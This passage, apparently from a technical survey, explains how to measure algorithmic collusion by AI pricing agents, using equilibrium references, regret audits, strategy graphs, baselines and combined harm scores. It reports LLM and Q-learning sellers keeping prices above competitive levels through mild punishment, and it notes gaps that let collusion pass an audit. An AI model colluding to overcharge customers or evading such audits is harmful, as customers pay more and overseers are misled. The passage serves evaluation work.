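A difference of about 1% in the price raises PPO's score by 0.07 and DQN's by 0.10. DQN's score moves more because it is lower, as the formula for errors in N predicts.

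The last row uses the wrong reference for this market, but it helps explain why these scores are lower than the 0.85 scored by Calvano and colleagues' programs. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the difference to a harder coordination problem. On the unlimited scale, though, the PPO pairs would score nearly as high. They earned what two airlines would earn at a price of about 1.75, compared with 1.77 for the earlier programs. Much of the drop comes from the higher zero point, so it doesn't mean that customers paid much less.

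The reference affected the experiment as well as the score, because the researchers built the list of available prices around it. The 15 prices ran from slightly below 1.693 to slightly above 1.925, and moving up one step from the Nash price already scores 0.18. The demand formula gives an average profit score of about 0.49 for two airlines that always pick prices at random from this list, so a score of 0.43 is weak evidence of collusion on its own. In another test, with a list based on the lower, unlimited Nash price, the programs still learned to charge above the competitive level.

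Price changes during training are better evidence. Prices first fell to the competitive level and then rose together. When the researchers forced a DQN airline to cut its price, its rival reacted only slightly, and the airline broke even over the whole episode. The punishment was therefore very mild, but just enough to make cutting the price pointless. The DQN airlines also cut their prices near the end of an episode, when a rival has little time left to respond.

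Tighter seat limits would make the score much more sensitive to errors in the reference equilibrium. The next table, calculated from the demand formula, shows the gap between Nash and monopoly profit, and how much a 1% error in Nash profit would shift the score of airlines that play Nash.

| Seats per period | Nash price | Gap in profit | Shift from a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.47 | 114.6 | 0.02 |
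| 440 | 1.68 | 40.4 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 1.83 | 6.8 | 0.49 |
| 380 | 1.89 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

At about 365 seats, the two reference prices coincide. Friedrich and colleagues found lower collusion scores in markets with smaller inventories and again suggest that coordination is harder there. They may be right, but a small error in the Nash price would also distort the score most in these markets.

### Testing a reference with exploitability

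An evaluator can check a computed equilibrium by testing whether any player can gain by changing strategy. The evaluator holds all the players' strategies fixed except one, searches for the strategy that earns that player the most, and records the gain, then repeats this for each of the other players. *Reinforcement Learning* calls the sum of these gains NashConv, a measure of exploitability. NashConv is zero only at an exact equilibrium. With two players, an ε-equilibrium has a NashConv of at most 2ε.

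This test is well suited to references from learning programs because it doesn't depend on how the program found its answer. It would have detected the problem with the airlines' price of 1.693, where each airline could gain about 1 per period. But a weak search for better strategies finds only small gains, even when larger ones exist, and makes a poor reference look sound. The evaluator should search with a different method from the one that produced the reference, start from many points, and first try the method on a game with a known equilibrium.

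Low exploitability also doesn't guarantee an accurate score. The airlines' combined gain of 2 per period is about 0.3% of their combined profit, which many evaluators would accept, but it came with an error of 0.10 in DQN's score. To see how much the error could matter, the evaluator can find the outcomes with the highest and lowest total profit among all those with equally low exploitability, and calculate the score with each as N. In a large game, this search may miss the extremes, so the true range may be wider.

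Exploitability doesn't test the cooperative reference, C, because a cartel's members can usually gain by cheating. The evaluator should instead look for any outcome with a higher total profit than C. If the agents score above 1 by more than noise can explain, they have found such an outcome.

### What to report about the reference

A score with a computed reference should come with enough detail for a reader to recalculate it:

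- The values of x, N and C in their original units, with the method used to find each reference and the rules it assumes, such as a seat limit.
- The list of choices the program considered, whether the agents had the same list, and how much the score changes with one step away from the Nash choice.
- The exploitability of the Nash reference, as a share of the reference gap as well as of profit, and the method used to search for better strategies.
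- The number of starting points, and every distinct equilibrium that the search found.
- For payoffs from a simulation, the number of runs per combination and the largest likely error in any payoff.
- The score recalculated with the lowest and highest plausible values of N and C.

The last item matters most. If the Cournot firms earn 33 and N could be anywhere from 31 to 33, the evaluator should report a score range of 0 to 0.40, and shouldn't claim that the firms colluded or that they competed. If they earn 35, the range is 0.67 to 0.80, and a more precise reference would hardly change the conclusion.

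## How can agents be scored when no equilibrium is known?

In a real market, or a simulation with thousands of artificial customers, an evaluator may not know the demand curve or the sellers' costs, and so can't calculate a Nash equilibrium as a reference. The evaluator can still score the agents by testing whether each one could have done better, using their bids to calculate a lower bound on welfare, examining how their strategies respond to events, or comparing them with other players.

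### Regret

An evaluator can measure regret, the most a player could have gained by switching strategies, without knowing the equilibrium. In the Cournot market with a price of 12 − *Q*, two firms that make 3.5 units each earn 17.50. Either could have earned 18.06 by making 4.25, so each has a regret of 0.56 per round. When both firms make the Nash output of 4 units, regret is zero.

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) build a statistical audit that treats a seller as non-colluding if its prices are close to the best response to its market, including its rivals' prices. A seller can therefore pass the audit regardless of what its rivals do.

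The audit uses calibrated regret. For each price *p* that the seller charged, the auditor takes all the rounds with that price and finds the replacement *q* that would have earned the most in them. With *T* rounds, a cost of *c* and sales of xₜ(q) at price *q* in round *t*, the regret is

(1/T) × Σₚ max_q Σ [(q − c)xₜ(q) − (p − c)xₜ(p)]

where the inner sum covers the rounds in which the seller charged *p*. A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, allows only one replacement price for the whole period.

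An example from the paper shows that calibrated regret can reveal collusive pricing when best-in-hindsight regret does not. Two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the better deal, if either is worth buying. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose instead that both sellers charge 0.66, but the first recognises customers who value both products at 0.50 or less and charges them 0.30. It earns 0.178 per customer, while the most it could earn with a single price is 0.177. Its best-in-hindsight regret is therefore below zero, although all the remaining customers face a collusive price. Its calibrated regret is positive, because it could have earned 0.013 more per customer by keeping the 0.30 price and replacing 0.66 with 0.60.

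If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. A correlated equilibrium is like a Nash equilibrium, except that prices may move together, as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays.

### What the audit needs

An auditor can see what a seller sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues therefore require each seller to log its price, its sales and the probability its algorithm assigned to each price in that round. Suppose a seller had a 5% chance of posting a certain price, posted it and sold 0.3 units. The auditor counts this as 0.3/0.05 = 6 units at that price, and counts zero for that price in rounds when the seller posted a different one. These estimates are correct on average, but individually very noisy.

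The number of rounds that guarantees an accurate audit is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where *k* is the number of prices, *P* the highest price, *r* the tolerated regret, *α* the accepted chance of error and *π* the smallest probability that the seller gives any price. With ten prices up to 1, a tolerance of 0.01, a 5% chance of error and at least a 1% chance of every price, this is about 170 billion rounds. Adding random prices to meet the 1% minimum could also raise the seller's regret by up to 0.10, ten times the tolerance. The formula is a worst case, and an audit may need far less data in practice.

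Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, acknowledge that the audit needs a lot of data and see it as best suited to online markets with very frequent sales. They also drop the rule that every price must have some chance of being posted. For a price the seller would never have posted, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow. That is the sales level at the nearest lower price the seller might have posted, or a sale to everyone if there is no such price. A seller that never experiments will usually fail the audit, because it can't rule out that a price cut would have been more profitable.

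Unknown costs are a more serious weakness. The auditor uses whichever plausible cost makes the seller's regret lowest. Hartline and colleagues tested this on Q-learning programs in the market with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Most runs ended with prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.30, so with a limit of 0.006 it would pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible. Regret is lower at 0.30 because, under the demand formula, a price of 0.60 against a rival's 0.65 maximizes profit for a seller whose cost is 0.26.

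An evaluator who runs the simulation avoids both problems. The evaluator knows the costs and can replay each round with a different price while keeping the customers and the rivals' prices fixed.

The audit also judges only one run, so a seller whose algorithm randomly decides whether to collude will pass if it doesn't collude in that run. A seller that prices badly without colluding can fail. Low regret also allows a fairly high collusion index, just as a small ε allowed a large error in the Nash reference. For example, two Cournot firms with a regret of only 0.09 each can have a collusion index of 0.36.

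Regret also measures distance from self-interested play, not harm. Households that pay nothing for street lighting have zero regret, and so do two hunters who always hunt hares instead of a stag, even though each group would do better by cooperating.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high when only one of two sellers uses a no-regret algorithm. The average regret of such an algorithm shrinks towards zero whatever its rival does.

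Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and a customer who will pay up to 1 buys from whichever seller charges less. The one-round equilibrium price is close to zero. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, and the other picks a price at random between 0 and 1 in every round. At a price of *p*, the learning seller makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, so it learns to charge 0.50. It then earns 0.25 on average, the random seller earns 0.125, and the customer pays 0.375. The random seller can't be threatening the learning seller, because it never reacts to the other's prices.

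The second seller can do better by choosing the right price distribution. Suppose it never charges less than 1/e, about 0.37, and charges more than *p* with probability 1/(e*p*). The learning seller then earns about 0.37 at any price from 0.37 to just below 1, and adjusting the distribution slightly makes the top of that range the most profitable. Each seller earns about 0.37, and the customer pays about 0.74 on average.

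Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay well above the competitive level whenever one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The second seller could make a quick profit by always undercutting the first, but the first would soon lower its prices too. They also find a pair of algorithms, neither containing a threat, where neither seller would gain by switching to another. They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

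Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that the outcome is non-competitive but isn't collusion, because only one seller is not playing its best response. In the first example, the random seller earns 0.125 but could have earned almost 0.50 by setting a price just under 0.50. The audit would pass the learning seller and fail its rival. Hartline adds that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulative seller from a naive one, and so must regulate both.

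The two sides disagree more about the meaning of "collusion" than about the facts, since prices can't stay above the competitive level if both sellers have low calibrated regret. The definition still matters when reading the literature, because papers can use the term broadly. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) explains the distinction, then uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level. An evaluator should report each agent's regret separately, because a group average would make the learning seller look equally responsible for the high prices.

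### A floor under welfare from observed bids

The evaluator of a live auction can see the bids but not what the items are worth to the bidders. Economists usually infer those values from the bids and then calculate efficiency. *Robust Data-Driven Guarantees in Auctions*, by Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis, describes such inference as precise but fragile, and worst-case bounds such as the price of anarchy as robust but coarse. *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* (2015), also by Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis, uses the observed bids to tighten the worst-case bound without inferring any bidder's value.

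The idea is easiest to follow in a first-price auction for one item, where the bidders' values are independent:

1. Suppose a bidder with value *v* expects a profit of *u*. If she is bidding as well as she can, no other bid *b* would earn her more, so the chance that *b* beats every rival is at most *u*/(*v* − *b*).
2. Her rivals' bids therefore can't be too low. The highest of them must average at least *v* − *u* − *u* ln(*v*/*u*). If the item is worth 100 euros to her and she expects a profit of 25, that is about 40 euros.
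3. The bidder who values the item most therefore either expects a good profit or faces high bids, and high bids mean high revenue for the seller. Profits plus revenue equal total welfare, so welfare can't be very low.

To turn this into a number, the evaluator calculates the average highest rival bid that each bidder faces, takes the largest of these averages, and divides it by the average winning bid. If the result is *μ*, the auction achieves at least this share of the best possible welfare:

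(1 − e^(−μ))/μ

At *μ* = 1, this is the 63% floor that holds for every first-price auction of this kind. If winning bids average 50 euros and no bidder faces rival bids that average more than 30, *μ* is 0.6 and the floor rises to 75%.

The improvement can be small. With three bidders whose values lie between 0 and 100, equilibrium bidding gives a *μ* of 44.4/50, or 0.89, and a floor of 66%, although the item always goes to the bidder who values it most. Hoy and colleagues, however, report a significant improvement over worst-case bounds in data from a sponsored-search system, where advertisers bid for places among search results.

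The floor can be wrong if the bidders collude. Suppose those three bidders take turns bidding 10 euros while the other two bid nothing. Each faces a rival bid of 10 euros in two auctions out of three, so *μ* is 0.67 and the formula gives a floor of 73%, but actual efficiency is 67%. Step 1 fails here because a bidder could often profit by outbidding the 10 euros.

An evaluator should therefore check the bidders' regret before relying on a worst-case bound on efficiency. Low regret is enough for many of these bounds to hold, and Roughgarden and colleagues extend them to bidders that use no-regret learning. If the evaluator assigned the bidders' values, as in most tests of AI bidders, calculating efficiency directly is simpler.

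### When prices never settle

Some markets have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each player makes a single definite choice. *Price Competition, Fluctuations and Welfare Guarantees* (Babaioff, Paes Leme and Sivan, 2014) gives an example with two sellers who each have two identical items. The buyer values the first and second items at 5 each, the third at 3 and the fourth at 1.

Suppose both sellers charge 3. Either can sell both its items by charging slightly less, so they take turns undercutting each other. Once the price falls below 1.50, selling two items brings in less than 3, so the next seller to move does better by charging 3 for the buyer's third item while its rival sells the other two. The rival then raises its own price to just under 3, and the undercutting starts again.

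This market clears at any price up to 1. An evaluator who used those prices as the competitive benchmark might suspect collusion, even though each seller is only maximising its revenue in the next period. A score based on the last few rounds would also depend on where in the cycle the run stopped, so the evaluator should average over complete cycles.

There is an equilibrium in which sellers draw their prices at random, but Babaioff and colleagues consider it unrealistic because real sellers' prices usually depend on recent ones. They propose an eventual welfare guarantee instead. The guarantee is a number *α* such that, from any starting prices, welfare will eventually be at least 1/*α* of the best possible in every period. If the items are identical and the sellers know the buyer's values, *α* is at most

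1 + ln[n/(n − m + 1)]

where *n* is the total number of items and *m* is the most that any one seller holds. In the example, *α* is 1.29, which guarantees 78% of the best welfare. The cycle actually achieves 13/14, or 93%, because the buyer takes three items at any price in it.

If the sellers are unsure of the buyer's values, *α* becomes *n*/(*n* − *m* + 1), and the guarantee in the example falls to 75%. The difference is much larger when one seller dominates. If that seller holds 90% of a large supply, the guarantees are about 30% with full information and 10% without it.

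The guarantee holds in every period after the early rounds, whereas most results about learning agents cover only long-run averages. But it assumes that sellers never look beyond the next period, so it doesn't cover agents that punish price cuts. It also fails when the items differ. Babaioff and colleagues construct markets in which welfare is close to zero most of the time, and periods of higher welfare become rarer as the number of sellers grows.

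### The shape of a strategy

Eschenbaum and Meylahn's method requires neither prices nor profits. They freeze two pricing programs, record what each would do in every possible situation, and draw an arrow from each situation to the one that follows. With 15 prices and a memory of one round, there are 225 situations. Every path eventually enters a loop, which may be a single pair of prices repeated forever.

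A small version with three prices and nine situations shows what they look for. If both programs always charge the Nash price, all nine arrows lead straight to the same situation. If the programs punish price cuts, most arrows lead to a low-price situation first, and only from there back to the high price. Three features of the graph reflect this:

| Feature | Always Nash | High price with punishment |
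|---|---|---|
| Most paths that pass through one situation outside the loop | 1 | 8 |
| Arrows that lead directly into the loop | 9 | 2 |
| Average steps to reach the loop | 0.89 | 1.67 |

They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, varying the weight on future profits so that some pairs competed and others colluded. Across all pairs, the correlations with Δ were 0.67 for the first feature, −0.67 for the second and 0.57 for the third. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation in Δ, so the graph gives only a rough estimate of Δ for any one pair.

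Part of the correlation comes from comparing patient programs with impatient ones. The first feature's correlation with Δ was 0.14 among programs that valued the next round's profit at 30% of current profit, and 0.73 among those that valued it at 95%. The method therefore works best on patient programs, which are also the most likely to collude.

The method misses collusion that ends for good after a single price cut, because the high price then sits in a separate part of the graph that the method leaves out. This happens in 27 of the 28 equilibria that scored 0 in the three-price market. Using the highest-priced loop instead doesn't help, because the correlation for the first feature across the 101 equilibria falls from 0.94 to about 0.02.

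The method can also raise false alarms. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired programs that had not trained together, prices were mostly competitive, but the graphs still had large bottlenecks left over from the old punishments. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose using the graph to decide where to investigate, not to prove collusion, and they give no cut-off.

Language models are much harder to examine this way. Four sellers that remember 20 rounds, as in Lee's markets, could face any of about 10⁹⁴ situations even with only 15 prices, and a model's answer to the same situation can vary from one query to the next. An evaluator could test only a sample. The forced-deviation test samples the situations that matter most, those just after a price cut.

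### Other players as the baseline

A baseline can also come from running the same game with different players. Four kinds are useful.

Comparing AI agents with human players helps show whether replacing people with AI makes things worse. The human and AI groups should be the same size, because laboratory evidence from Huck and colleagues (2004), cited by Lee, suggests that collusion is harder with more firms. Real markets sometimes allow a similar comparison. In research on German petrol stations that Lee also cites, margins rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

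Random play needs only a list of actions, and it shows how much of a score comes from that list. Beating it takes little competence, but its collusion score can be hard to exceed, since two random sellers in the standard test market score about 0.50.

Having one agent control all the roles gives an estimate of the cooperative outcome. If that agent misses the best outcome, the estimate will be too low, which inflates positive scores.

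Rematching agents with new partners shows how much their scores depend on having trained together. In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's 500 rematched pairs, the average Δ was 0.14, compared with 0.65 for pairs that had trained together. If the rematched pairs' average is set to 0 and monopoly to 1, the pairs that trained together score (0.65 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.14) = 0.59. If random play is set to 0 instead, they score about 0.30.

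Agents that haven't trained together make a poor baseline if they already share the same habits. Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers scored 0.92 together without any joint training, so nearly all of their restraint would count as normal under a baseline made from such pairs.

### A market with unknown demand

In the earlier market example, the price is either 9 − *Q* or 15 − *Q*, with equal chances, and two firms choose their output without knowing which. Suppose the evaluator doesn't know the demand formula but does know that production costs nothing. One pair of firms always makes 4 units each, the equilibrium output given what they know. Another pair always makes 3.5 each.

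| Method | What the evaluator needs | 4 units each | 3.5 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Sales results at other outputs | 0 | 0.56 per firm per round |
| Welfare floor from bids | An auction | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Strategy graph | Access to the frozen programs | Looks competitive | Looks competitive |
| Strangers at 0, one controller at 1 | Extra runs with the same agents | 0 | 0.75 |

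Regret works well here. The full-information benchmark gave the first pair misleading scores, but their average regret is zero because neither firm could have done better by always producing a different amount. Measuring regret takes many rounds if the evaluator can't replay them. With demand this variable, the evaluator would need about 3,450 rounds at each of two outputs, 3.5 and 4.25, to put a gain of 0.56 two standard errors above zero.

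The strategy graph is the same for both pairs, because firms that never change their output have the same graph whatever that output is. It would flag the second pair only if they kept output low by punishing each other. The last row assumes that strangers make 4 units each and that a single controller finds the best output of 6. If strangers also made 3.5 units each, the second pair would score 0.

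Regret and the baselines are therefore worth using together. Regret shows which firm is holding back, even if all the available opponents do the same. The extra baseline runs give a scale for comparison and measure the effect on customers directly, without the demand formula. The second pair's customers pay 5 per unit on average, compared with 4 when the firms make 4 units each.

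## Can scores from different games be combined into one measure of risk?

Combining interpolation indices from different games into one number leaves out how much is at stake in each game. Each index is divided by the gap between its game's reference outcomes, so 0 and 1 mark those outcomes in every game, however large or small the gap is.

Suppose two pricing agents score 0.9 in a market with a reference gap of 4 euros and 0.2 in a market with a gap of 1,000 euros. The plain average of the scores is 0.55. The agents took 3.60 euros of excess profit in the first market and 200 euros in the second, which is 203.60 out of a possible 1,004 euros, or 0.20.

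The plain average suits an evaluator who treats each market as one test of how the agents behave and expects to use the agents in many other markets. The 0.20 figure weights each score by its gap, so the large market counts 250 times as much as the small one. That suits someone who wants to know how much of the available money the agents took in these two markets.

Calculating the share requires all figures to be in the same unit. If the large market's figures were in cents, its gap would be 10 euros and the share would be 0.40. The share also depends on how common each kind of market is. With a thousand small markets for every large one, the share rises to 0.76.

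If measured profit has the same standard error in both markets, the standard error of the small market's score is 250 times that of the large market's. Nearly all the uncertainty in the combined score of 0.55 then comes from the market with less money in it.

Neither figure measures harm to customers. Suppose both markets work like the earlier Cournot market, except that the large one has 250 times as many customers, and the agents charge no more than the monopoly price. Customers then lose about 10 euros in the small market and 417 in the large one, compared with the Nash outcome. The loss in the large market is 12% of what customers would lose under a monopoly, although the agents there took 20% of the possible excess profit.

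### Giving the scores a common direction

A high score is usually good in a commons game and bad in a pricing game. A model that scores 0.9 in the commons game and 0.1 in the pricing game averages 0.5. So does a model with the scores reversed, although it depletes the lake and overcharges customers.

An evaluator can fix this by turning both into harm scores. The collusion index already rises with harm, and subtracting the commons score from 1 gives a score that does too. The table compares the two averages for four simple strategies.

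| Behaviour | Commons score | Collusion index | Average of raw scores | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in both games | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plays one-round Nash in both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cooperates only in the commons | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cooperates only on prices | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The raw average measures how cooperative a model is, regardless of who benefits. The harm average measures whether it cooperates in the right games, but gives the same 0.5 to a model that always cooperates and one that never does. These models need opposite corrections, so an evaluator should still report both games' scores.

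The harm average also needs a floor, or one price war could cancel out the harm from several cartels.

### What studies of human players could compare

Economists have faced the same problem in combining experiments on people, since a meta-analysis must first put the results of many studies on a common scale. In *How Much Collusion?*, Engel (2007) did this for some 500 experimental settings with a few competing sellers. He used two scales, both with 1 at the joint-profit maximum. One put 0 at the competitive equilibrium, to measure how far the market was from competition. The other put 0 at the Nash equilibrium, to measure how well that equilibrium predicted behaviour.

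A 1963 experiment shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Three sellers chose quantities in a market where total output was 60 in the competitive equilibrium, 45 in the Nash equilibrium and 30 at the joint-profit maximum. Groups produced 48.1 on average, which scores 40% on a scale from the competitive output to the joint-profit output, but −21% if the scale starts at the Nash output.

The choice of zero point also changes the average across the whole literature. In *Tacit Collusion*, Engel (2015) expanded the collection to 657 treatments from 140 papers. The average score was 49% measured from competition and −14% measured from Nash, with a median of 3%. He couldn't calculate the Nash version for 57 treatments. For merger policy, he preferred the competitive zero point because customers can pay too much even when sellers play Nash.

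The 49% depends on which markets researchers chose to study, so it isn't an estimate of how much people collude in general. Two-seller treatments averaged about 56% and four-seller treatments about 30%. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) also found that collusion fell as the number of firms rose from two to three to four. The average score on a test suite for AI agents could therefore rise or fall simply because the suite included more or fewer two-seller markets.

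Engel's collection also left out most experiments on auctions and on games whose instructions didn't describe a market. He had found in an earlier experiment that people were less likely to cooperate when told they were competing in a market. Scores from two games with identical payoffs may therefore not belong in the same average if the instructions differ.

He also ran each analysis twice, the second time allowing for possible similarities between treatments from the same paper. Several effects were then no longer statistically significant. The same caution applies to AI tests, because ten games that share a prompt template don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

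*Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) collected 122 public-goods treatments and 50 market treatments with competing sellers, all with groups of more than two. In the public-goods games, the average contribution was 0.40 of the endowment. In the markets, the degree of collusion averaged −0.15 and ranged from −2.40 to 0.90.

Both measures are interpolation indices with 0 at the Nash equilibrium, but the averages don't show that people are more cooperative in public-goods games. Nobody can contribute less than nothing in those games, so every mistake raises the score, and people who contributed at random would average 0.50. Sellers can score below 0 by competing harder than in the Nash equilibrium, and in groups of more than two they often do. Fiala and Suetens therefore analysed the two sets separately.

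They could still compare the direction of an effect. When players saw what every other member of the group had earned, cooperation fell in both kinds of game. With other features held constant, contributions fell by about 12 percentage points and the degree of collusion fell by about 0.64, which Fiala and Suetens warn is not in percentage points. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of scores in its own sample gives 0.9 and 1.3, but these figures aren't truly comparable either, because the standard deviation depends on which treatments researchers ran.

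Showing everyone's earnings also has opposite effects on welfare, hurting the group in a public-goods game but helping customers in a market. An evaluator who shows agents their rivals' profits in some games but not others could mistake the effect of this information for a difference between the games.

### How tempting it was to cheat

An interpolation index measures how far a group moved towards cooperation, but not how strongly the game rewarded cheating. Fiala and Suetens recorded this separately for the markets in their sample, with an index based on the work of the economist James Friedman:

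F = (payoff from full cooperation − Nash payoff) / (payoff from cheating − payoff from full cooperation)

F is what a player loses in each later round if cooperation ends, divided by what the player gains once by cheating while the others cooperate. A low F means cheating is tempting.

In the Cournot market, F is (18 − 16)/(20.25 − 18), or 0.89. If cheating ends cooperation for good, cooperating yields at least as much as cheating when *δ*, the weight on the next round's payoff, is at least 1/(1 + F). The table applies both formulas to games from earlier sections.

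| Game | F | Lowest *δ* at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pricing market, four sellers | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Cournot market, two firms | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Standard pricing market, two sellers | 1.54 | 0.39 |
| Street lighting, ten households | 2.86 | 0.26 |

A collusion index of 0.9 is stronger evidence of a tendency to collude when it comes from four sellers than from two in the same kind of market, because each of the four had more to gain by cheating relative to what it would lose later.

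Human data give this some support. Across 46 market treatments, the degree of collusion was about 0.31 higher for each increase of 1 in F. When Fiala and Suetens removed studies designed to test feedback, leaving 24 treatments, the relationship was weaker and no longer significant. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* concludes that smaller markets are more collusive because incentives change or the collusive outcome becomes more obvious, rather than purely because there are fewer firms.

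F also leaves out what a player loses by cooperating alone, which is a serious risk in the street-lighting game. A household that pays in all 20 of its euros while nobody else contributes ends up with 6. F is therefore better reported beside the score than used to correct it.

### Common bands and probabilities of harm

Recent frameworks for testing AI systems are designed to make very different measurements comparable. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) converts each measurement to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). It assigns each metric to a family with its own thresholds and direction, so that scores where higher is better are not added to scores where lower is better.

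Bands don't restore the information about stakes. Under the framework's thresholds for rates where lower is better, a collusion index of 0.9 would fall in band 0 and an index of 0.2 in band 1. The two markets from the start of this section would look almost equally bad, and the bands wouldn't show that one had 250 times as much money at stake. A score below 0 would have no band.

One of the families gives the highest band to results inside a target range and lower bands to results further away on either side. This would be useful for games in which both extremes are bad. In Kumar and colleagues' collective-risk game, for example, it would penalise groups that contributed far too much as well as groups that gave nothing.

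Raza and colleagues report separate scores for eight dimensions, such as safety and fairness. Anyone who wants a weighted total has to declare and justify the weights before scoring. Some failures also override the normal scoring bands. For example, if at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety band is 0 however well it does on other safety tests.

One proposed measure for groups of agents, not yet used, is the share of all their actions that are unsafe. It would have the same weighting problem as the pooled profit share. If one agent takes 1,000 safe actions and another takes 10 unsafe ones, the group's rate is about 1%, even though all of the second agent's actions were unsafe. An evaluator should also report each agent's rate.

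Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, use probabilities instead of bands. Their simulator, SWARM, estimates the probability *p* that each interaction between agents was beneficial. It combines signs such as task progress and the amount of rework into a score *v* between −1 and 1, then calculates

p = 1/(1 + e^(−2v))

"Toxicity" is the average of 1 − *p* over all interactions the agents accepted. SWARM reports welfare separately. In a series of simulations with mostly rule-based agents, raising a tax on transactions from 0% to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72, while toxicity rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. A combined score could have hidden that the tax made both worse, or suggested that it had improved safety somewhat.

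The paper's main comparison is less convincing. The group under strict rules had the same toxicity as the group with no rules, 0.300, and 40% less welfare. But it also included an openly adversarial agent and an extra opportunist, and its payoffs were different. The rules may have prevented harm that these agents would otherwise have caused.

The toxicity figures are also hard to interpret as probabilities. Because *v* can't exceed 1, even a perfect interaction has a toxicity of 0.12. The researchers also chose the 2 in the formula. If every interaction had a toxicity of 0.30, changing the 2 to a 4 would lower the toxicity to 0.16 without any change in behaviour. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the formula against human judgements of harm.

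An average toxicity of 0.30 also doesn't show how the risk is spread across interactions. Every interaction might have a 30% chance of being harmful, or 30% of them might be almost certainly harmful and the rest almost certainly fine. The expected number of harmful interactions is about the same in both cases, but in the second a filter could remove most of the harmful ones. A chart of all the *p* values would show the difference.

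### Averages, worst cases and separate scores

Suppose an evaluator has given every game a harm score between 0 and 1, and two models get these results:

| Model | Pricing | Auction | Public goods | Commons | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The models have the same average because B's good behaviour in three games offsets its failure in the commons game. Averaging is reasonable if the four kinds of harm are about equally serious and the company will use the model equally in all four settings, but it is a bad basis for deciding whether B can manage a fishery.

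The worst score makes B's failure obvious, and it suits a company that can't control where customers will use its model. But it penalises thorough testing, because measurement error tends to push it up as more games are added. If a model's true harm score is 0.3 in every game and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, its worst result will average about 0.40 over four games and 0.49 over twenty. The worst score also doesn't account for stakes. In the two pricing markets, it would be 0.9, from the market where the agents took 3.60 euros.

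For most purposes, an evaluator should report separate scores, which avoid both problems. Each score should appear with its raw gain, reference gap and direction, and with F for repeated games. If a decision requires a single number, the evaluator should choose weights that reflect how often the agents will face each situation and how much harm a failure there would do. B could still be the better choice for a shop that only needs pricing software.

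### Do the scores predict harm elsewhere?

Weights based on real use only help if scores in a test game are related to what happens in that use. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term criterion validity for whether a benchmark correlates with results in the real task. They warn that an agent's decisions in a game-like test may not carry over to other settings.

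One proposal is to multiply a simulation's failure rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less realistic simulations. If 5% of simulated fisheries collapse, a factor of 3 gives a planning figure of 15%. This doesn't work for a collusion index, because tripling a score of 0.75 gives 2.25, which is more than a perfect cartel could score.

Neither framework comes with evidence that its scores predict harm in deployment. Raza and colleagues leave that question to future work, and Aiersilan and Savitt's toxicity is itself an estimate rather than observed harm. Kumar and colleagues came closer by comparing game play with later teamwork, but their results were mixed and they measured the quality of reports rather than harm. The research on German petrol stations measured margins in real markets but didn't link them to the same software's scores in a test game.

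Engel used experiments with human players to predict changes in collusion rather than its level. His example was Airtours, a British holiday company whose planned merger would have reduced the number of large competitors from four to three. The European Commission had opposed the merger and lost in court. Across the laboratory markets, collusion was about 20 percentage points higher with fewer than four sellers, after allowing for other features of the case. Engel thought this supported the Commission, but he wrote that experiments can't settle such cases on their own or predict the exact degree of collusion.

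Even the type of participant may affect scores. In Engel's data, managers colluded about 21 points more than other participants, although the difference wasn't significant once he allowed for similarities between results from the same paper. If moving from students to managers can change a score that much, moving from a 300-round game to a real shop could easily change it as much.

Researchers could test prediction directly:

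1. Score many models in the test games and publish a forecast of how much harm each will cause in a more realistic setting.
2. Run the same models there, with different instructions and unfamiliar partners, and measure losses to customers or damage to the resource.
3. Check whether the game scores predict those losses better than simpler information, such as each model's size or its maker.
4. Repeat the test with models released later.

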